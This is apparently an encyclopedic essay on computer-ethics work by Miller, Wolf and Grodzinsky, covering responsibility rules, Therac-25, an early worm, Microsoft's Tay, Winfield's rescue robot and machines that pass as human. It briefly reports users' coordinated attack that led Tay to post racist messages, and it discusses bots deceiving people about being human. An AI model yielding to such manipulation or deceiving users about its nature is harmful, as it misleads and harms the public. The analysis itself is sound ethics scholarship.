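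The volunteers' responsibility does not reduce the organisers'. Under Rule 2, each volunteer is responsible for the effects he or she could foresee, and these included blocking the websites, which was the purpose of the attack. This holds even if 10,000 computers took part and the attack would have gone much the same with 9,999. On a fixed-sum view, by contrast, each volunteer would bear almost no responsibility.

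The penumbra in this case was the companies' customers, who lost access to their own financial information. Grodzinsky and colleagues call the attack an apparent act of civil disobedience, but add that most participants, unlike traditional protesters, did little to make their identities known. This objection fits well with The Rules, since it is difficult for anonymous participants to be answerable to the people they affect.

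"Knowingly" is easy to apply here because the volunteers knew what the software was for. It would be harder to apply to someone who installed a free game and clicked through a licence that mentioned lending spare computing power to others. The Rules do not specify how much a user has to know. Rule 4 requires a reasonable effort, which suggests that users cannot plead ignorance of something they could easily have found out, and Rule 5 forbids the game's maker to hide the clause.

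### Harms that nobody foresaw

The case of an early computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, tests the limit in Rule 1. Its inventor released it on the Internet as an experiment, and it spread much faster than he expected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the researcher Batya Friedman asked whether he was negligent if the consequences were truly unanticipated and the whole field had little experience with such programs.

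The duty to predict covers much of this case. The inventor did not foresee how fast the program would spread, but he knew it would copy itself onto other people's machines, and a trial on an isolated network might have revealed the speed. People are also expected to foresee more as experience grows, so nobody could offer the same excuse today. But a new kind of harm may still appear that no reasonable effort would have predicted, and it may be over before monitoring detects it. Under The Rules, nobody is responsible for that effect. Rule 1 does make people responsible for the artifact itself as well as for its foreseeable effects, so the makers would presumably still have to explain what happened and help repair the harm.

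A more worrying gap comes from the words "by that person" in Rule 2. If a company divides its work finely enough, no employee may know enough to foresee the harm. This Anthro Life's *Developing Responsible AI with David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus*, an interview about their study of the AI supply chain, connects this problem with modular software development, in which developers each work on a part. According to the interview, many AI engineers do not think it is their job to ensure that the systems they work on are ethical. Under Rule 4, the engineers must ask where their parts will go. When they cannot find out, the managers who divided the work are the best candidates for responsibility, since they could foresee that nobody would see the whole system.

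### Weighing blame

Even if everyone involved with the Therac-25 was responsible, the rules should help distinguish a careless executive from a misled operator. Taken alone, Rule 3 seems harsh on the operators, who knowingly used the machine. One testified that she had become used to its cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patient safety, and tended to ignore them. Loui and Miller thought the operators could not be blamed, because they had followed standard procedures and the screens were misleading. Rule 2 leads to nearly the same result because it ties responsibility to what each person could foresee. The developers could have foreseen that people would learn to ignore constant, obscure warnings, but an operator could hardly have guessed that a patient was receiving an overdose that the screen did not show.

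Foreseeability does not always determine who is more responsible. A junior tester may foresee an accident more clearly than the chief executive but have far less power to prevent it. The Rules include no weighting for power, pay or seniority, so anyone ranking the people in the Therac-25 case by blame would have to look elsewhere for such considerations.

Johnson and her colleague Merel Noorman addressed the difficulty by focusing on what happens before an accident. In Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), they cite The Rules as an example of guidance that encourages people to allocate responsibility clearly, and credit Miller with starting and leading the work. Their own recommendations cover more groups, including policy makers, financiers, managers and journalists. Like Hew, they trace any responsibility gap to people's decisions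 to deploy unpredictable systems.

They illustrate this with a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver remote care. Engineers are responsible for testing it, the hospital for training its operators, and the buyers for checking that it will not disrupt other procedures. If the robot then injures a visitor, investigators can ask who failed to do an assigned task, which is easier than dividing a shared responsibility afterward. Johnson and Noorman also want people to settle these assignments early in development, because later design decisions can rule some of them out. For example, a recorder that logs the robot's operation can help investigators trace an accident only if someone has built it in.

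### What a voluntary text can change

The Rules do not belong to any organisation, unlike professional codes of ethics such as the Software Engineering Code, which Miller helped to write. Both professionals and ordinary computer users can sign them. This suits Rule 3, since no professional association could have bound the WikiLeaks volunteers. But Davis and colleagues acknowledge that it also raises questions about their authority, because The Rules "are not exactly a code of ethics".

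Loui and Miller, drawing partly on earlier work by Davis, write that a code backed by an organisation can provide grounds for expelling members and allow an engineer to object to unsafe work with the support of the whole profession. In the early 1970s, three engineers on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system near San Francisco found dangerous flaws in its automatic train control. Their managers ignored them, so they went to a member of the board, who told the newspapers, and they lost their jobs. When they sued, the professional association IEEE told the court that engineering codes of ethics had required them to act. An engineer who had only signed The Rules would have no such support. Even with the IEEE's support, the three never got their jobs back, although an accident later proved them right.

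The Rules fill a gap by covering users. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it, it's how you use it* (2022) criticises AI guidelines for usually dealing with how people build systems and neglecting how people use them. It also says that those in charge of ethics at a company often review a system long after someone senior has decided to build it for a particular client, and have no power to turn the client away. The Rules share this weakness, since signing them would not give ethics reviewers that power.

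Legislators have stronger means. Rutgers' *First do no harm* proposes broader negligence and product liability laws for digital products, with penalties proportional to the harm. It also proposes that insurers refuse to cover developers who do not reduce foreseeable risks. These measures would give companies a financial reason to make the predictions that Rule 1 requires on moral grounds. However, liability law is a poor substitute for Rule 2, because a firm can meet its legal obligation by paying its share of the damages while its engineers may still owe the victims an explanation.

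It is not known whether The Rules have changed anyone's conduct. Grodzinsky and colleagues noted that the signatories so far already understood computing from the developer's side, and that any wider effect would have to appear at the level of society (LoAS). They acknowledged that The Rules could even reduce public trust if professionals resisted the responsibilities assigned to them. They planned to look for empirical evidence that trustworthy conduct by developers and users matters to society, but such evidence would not show that The Rules produce that conduct.

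## What developers owe when software learns or seems human

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter to learn how people talk. Tay was soon posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) compared Tay with Google Photos, which had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas in 2015. They traced both failures to the nature of learning software, and argued that developers who expose the public to it take on "an additional burden of care".

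### Why ignorance is no excuse

Peter Lee, speaking for Microsoft, said the team had built filters, studied how diverse groups of users interacted with Tay, and stress-tested it under various conditions. Some users had then made a coordinated attack on a weakness the team had missed. Lee took full responsibility for the oversight but said Microsoft could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

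This is a reasonable defence against the charge of missing a particular trick, since no team can list every trick that strangers might try. Miller and colleagues instead argued that Tay's developers should have expected that it might behave in ways they had not foreseen, because software that changes in response to its users always has weaknesses of this kind. Adapting a legal maxim, they wrote that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". Their 2008 paper on the designer's table had already called such ignorance an ethical lapse, shared by the designers, buyers, trainers and deployers of an artificial agent.

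This argument stretches the meaning of "foreseeable" in The Rules. A developer who cannot foresee a particular harm may still foresee that some harm is likely, and can limit how many people it reaches. Taken too far, the argument would forbid releasing any complicated program, since they all produce surprises. It applies to Microsoft because precautions were available. Miller and colleagues thought that Microsoft should at least have had people monitor Tay for its first 24 hours. If employees had checked its tweets before they appeared, the public would have seen none of the offensive ones, and the attackers would probably have thought that Tay was immune. Checking the tweets would have forced Microsoft to run Tay on a smaller scale, which would also have limited the damage.

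They were also unsure whether Microsoft acted because its own staff noticed the tweets or because Twitter users objected. A week later, the company accidentally put Tay back online while working on it, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas.

Miller and colleagues preferred Candid's approach to Microsoft's. Candid was a social media platform whose learning software scored users' posts and held back the worst. A mistake by the software affected one person, who could rewrite the post. The comparison is slightly unfair to Microsoft, which wanted software that could take part in a conversation, a task Candid's software didn't have to do because it only classified what people wrote.

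### The four demands and language models

The Tay paper sets out four obligations for developers whose software learns from the public. One is to control the environment in which the software first learns. For Tay, that would have meant regulating what people could say to it and using people who had opted in.

The second demand is for better laws and something like the institutional review boards that approve university research on human subjects. Miller and colleagues illustrated the need with a fatal crash in which Tesla's autopilot failed to distinguish a white tractor-trailer from the sky. The autopilot software did not learn, but they considered its use on public roads an experiment. The driver of the tractor-trailer had not agreed to take part in it, unlike the Tesla driver, who died.

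Developers should also be exceptionally open about what they do not know, because a review board needs that information most. They should do more testing and filtering than they would for other software, and allow more time before their software affects anyone outside the development process.

These demands are milder than the three authors' position in 2011, when they wrote that they wanted artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They thought the duty to protect the public should restrict self-modifying code in almost all situations and limit the use of neural networks. The industry did the opposite, and the leading AI systems are now built on neural networks.

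Many of those systems fall outside the definition of learning software. A company trains a language model, fixes its weights (the numbers that determine its responses) and releases it, and conversations with users don't change the weights. A chatbot that seems to learn a user's preferences often only stores notes and adds them to the text given to the fixed model. Like Floridi and Sanders's webbot, it looks more adaptable to the user at LoA1 than to the developer at LoA2. If the company trains a later model on the conversations, the learning happens between releases, when the company has time to test the new model.

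When a model's weights are fixed, testers can at least examine the program that people will use. But Miller and colleagues also objected that developers of learning software could not explain its errors. With traditional software, they wrote, some group of people understands the code well enough to connect an error to its cause, and they thought this was possible because the code stays the same after release. A language model with fixed weights also stays the same, yet its developers often cannot say which weights produced a harmful answer or how to correct them without causing new errors. This objection therefore applies even to a model that never learns from its users.

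Developers who cannot read a program have to rely on testing it, and they can use Miller's formula for software that has passed every test to estimate how much testing they need. Suppose a model that no longer changes passes 10,000 safety tests that resemble ordinary use. Its estimated chance of failure is 1/10,002 per conversation, so a service with a million conversations a day should expect about 100 failures daily. Attackers like those who targeted Tay could cause more, because they look for inputs that ordinary use seldom produces.

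Somebody also has to decide whether the results are good enough for release. Microsoft withdrew Tay only after the public had seen the damage. A company that holds back a model because it fails safety tests does better, and partly meets the demands in the Tay paper, but it is still judging its own product by its own standards.

Miller and colleagues thought that developers and enthusiasts were too close to the decision about how much risk the public should bear, so they wanted outside review. Voluntarily hiring an auditor would not fully meet this demand, because an auditor may lack a review board's power to refuse permission before an experiment begins. An auditor could still help with openness if the company discloses what it does not understand about its models.

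The demand for a controlled learning environment needs the most adapting to apply to language models. These models learn mainly from training data, much of which developers collect from the Internet, so controlling their environment means choosing that data carefully.

### Winfield's robot and the "ethical trap"

Developers also have to describe their machines accurately, which is harder when a machine appears to make moral choices. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that could put itself at risk to protect another. It used a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts the results of each action the robot could take next and rates the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their introductory example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole:

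| Robot's next action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and right and collides with the person at low speed before the person reaches the hole.

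For the experiment, the team used small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the consequence engine, which ran on a laptop and could simulate about 30 possible actions every half second, looking ten seconds ahead. Robot H stood in for a human and could not detect the hole. When H was alone with A, A diverted it from the hole every time. The team then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

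In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) explained that A sometimes "dithers". It started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned, and ran out of time to reach either. The engine recalculated every half second, and the team had deliberately given A no rule for choosing between the two robots. When A did save one, it was often because small differences in timing had let it detect that robot's danger first.

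Rutkin's *New Scientist* report, *Ethical trap* (2014), had a headline about a "robot paralysed by choice of who to save". Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky replied in *This "Ethical Trap" Is for Roboticists, Not Robots* (2017). They accepted that computers make decisions, in the sense of choosing between options, but argued that a decision is ethical only if it is part of a process through which the agent develops ethical expertise. A young doctor who breaks bad news clumsily, reflects on it and does better next time would meet this test. Robot A would not, because it followed the same rule from the first run to the last, and its 14 failures changed nothing in its program. Miller and his colleagues concluded that it was misleading to suggest that the robot had made ethical decisions.

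Winfield had claimed less than the headline suggested. In the blog post, Winfield denied that the robot was ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept, and in a reply to a reader admitted to "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence" in describing it. Hutt (2016), in *How to build an ethical robot*, quotes Winfield calling such a machine an "ethical zombie" because it behaves ethically only as people have programmed it to.

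Winfield did, however, defend calling his robots "ethical". In Elektor Magazine's *Professor Alan Winfield*, he says that "being programmed to behave ethically does not mean you are not ethical", although his robots, unlike human adults, cannot choose to behave otherwise. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he also argues that the robot has a consequentialist ethics, one based on the results of actions, because it can estimate those results by simulation.

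Winfield and his critics agree on how the robot works, so their dispute is mostly about vocabulary. The dispute still matters because readers who believe that a robot faced a moral dilemma may forget to ask what its makers decided. Winfield's team made an ethical decision when it left out a rule for choosing between H and H2, partly because it thought ethicists should write that rule.

However, a predictable agent can never pass the critics' test, because it develops no expertise of any kind. The machines most likely to pass are those that learn, which the same three authors consider the most dangerous.

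*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a later version of Winfield's robot that can call out "danger!" to another robot standing in for a person. If the other robot replies that it has understood, the first robot reclassifies it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets it continue. The first robot has updated its information about the other robot but not its own rule for acting, so it would probably fail the test too. A system that revised its rule for acting after bad outcomes would be harder to exclude, unless ethical expertise requires understanding as well as improvement.

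### Machines that pass for people

Developers can also mislead people through the design of the machine itself. In *Behind the Mask*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2015) considered machines that masquerade as human. In a 2012 conference version of the paper, they had defined a masquerading machine as one that a person in a given situation cannot distinguish from a human. Such a machine might lie when asked what it is, or it might regularly announce that it is a machine but act so much like a person that people forget.

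They asked whether masquerading is evil in the sense of Floridi's information ethics, where evil means damage to the "infosphere", the whole environment of information. Their answer depended on the circumstances. A robot that plays Abraham Lincoln in a museum is harmless, but one that poses as a bank customer to rob the bank is not. The deception might be good in another case they imagined, where dementia patients are too dangerous for human carers and feel calmer if they think their robot carers are people.

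Most of the harm they describe comes from people making decisions based on false information. In an office fire, for example, rescuers might save a well-liked robot while human beings die. Bots that pose as people online also harm outsiders, because human visitors to many websites have to spend time on Captchas, the puzzles meant to keep bots out.

The conference paper concludes that developers must tell users "again and again" that a human-like device is a robot. One of the paper's own examples gives good reason to doubt that this will be enough. The sociologist Sherry Turkle gave robot babies and pets to nursing-home residents, who became so attached to them that she could not take them back. One resident said, "She listens to me." People who rely on a machine may stop noticing the reminders, so they can be left with a false picture of it even when the developer has been entirely honest.

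Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015), in *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*, gave developers a more general standard. Deception is unacceptable by default, and developers must justify each exception. This is more flexible than Rule 5, which simply tells developers not to deceive users, because it allows deceptions that are easy to justify, such as the museum's Lincoln.

Tay's case is less clear. Its Twitter account identified it as a bot, but users had to make a special effort to find that text, and every tweet came with a picture of a young white woman. Miller and colleagues saw this as an attempt at implicit deception. By the 2015 standard, Microsoft should have explained why Tay needed a human face. Generative AI may give developers more to justify. The philosopher Judith Simon distinguishes four related forms of deception that result from it, according to the University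 of Hamburg's *Newly published* (2025).

A human-like design also affects people who never chose to use the machine. hitchBOT was a talking robot that crossed Canada in 2014 by hitching rides from strangers, and vandals destroyed it in Philadelphia a year later. Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller studied brief encounters like these, with neither the robot's owner nor its operator present, in *Applying a Social-Relational Model to Explore the Curious Case of hitchBOT* (2019). They used theories in which a robot's moral standing, or its claim to consideration, depends on how people relate to it.

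Under such theories, the robot's standing can vary from stranger to stranger because each relates to it differently. Developers influence that standing through the interface they design, which affects how strangers respond to the robot. Grodzinsky and colleagues concluded that developers "cannot wash their hands of responsibility" for these encounters, or for the effect of social robots on relationships between people. The three also wrote about the ethics of augmented reality devices such as Google Glass, which add digital information to what the wearer sees.

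### Trusting an agent of unknown kind

The 2011 paper that called for boringly predictable agents also introduced a model in which trust is a decision to delegate something important to another party, expecting to gain from it. Trust involves risk, and the less one knows about the other party, the more trust the decision requires. Good results encourage people to keep trusting.

The model borrows its structure from object-oriented programming, in which specific classes inherit the features of a general one. Each party is either a person or an artificial agent, and they deal with each other either face to face or electronically. That gives 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, classes:

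| Who trusts whom | Face to face | Electronically |
|---|---|---|
| A person trusts a person | A patient trusts the surgeon in the room | Colleagues trust each other by email alone |
| A person trusts an artificial agent | A visitor follows a robot guide | A shopper relies on a web bot |
| An artificial agent trusts a person | A robot hands a tool to a worker | A web bot accepts a customer's order |
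| An artificial agent trusts an artificial agent | Two robots communicate in sign language | Two web bots exchange data |

An artificial agent's "trust" may be just an IF/THEN statement whose designer assumed the other party would probably behave as expected. When Grodzinsky and colleagues applied the model to The Rules in 2012, they focused on trust between people, with the computing artifact as the medium. On this view, people who seem to trust a machine have a trust relationship with the people who made and deployed it.

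Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Implications for Definitions of Trust*, revised the model because people can no longer be sure which class they are in. An employee of a multinational company sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. The employee thought this was a case of one person trusting others. To cover such cases, Wolf and colleagues added an unknown agent, written "?", which can trust or be trusted by a person or an artificial agent. This adds four classes, for a total of twelve. The new classes are all electronic because Wolf and colleagues thought no robot could yet pass for a human in the same room.

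They also questioned whether people should still trust one another by default. A professor who teaches online might reasonably distrust every student until evidence shows that the student is a person who does their own work. This protects the professor from fraud, but honest students have to prove themselves, much as people do with Captchas.

Wherever someone trusts an artificial agent, the revised model also includes the agent's developers and any training data. A solid arrow runs from the developers to the agent, because the agent's existence always depends on human decisions. The arrow from a human truster to the developers is dotted, because the truster may not realise they are relying on the developers.

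"Developers" here includes people who clean and label data, and the model uses the same symbol for people who embed an agent in a wider system. In the $25 million fraud, that symbol would seem to cover both the makers of the deepfake software and the criminals who used it, although they deserve very different amounts of blame. Investigators could use the model to identify people to question, but they would still need to ask what each of them knew and intended.

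Buechner (2025) argues in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational* that programmers cannot, even in principle, give systems such as ChatGPT a self of their own, and that it is rational not to trust these systems in several circumstances. In Wolf and colleagues' model, a chatbot without a self might still be worth relying on if its developers had earned that trust. They doubt that many developers have, and criticise companies for rushing chatbots to market before anyone can assess their security weaknesses.
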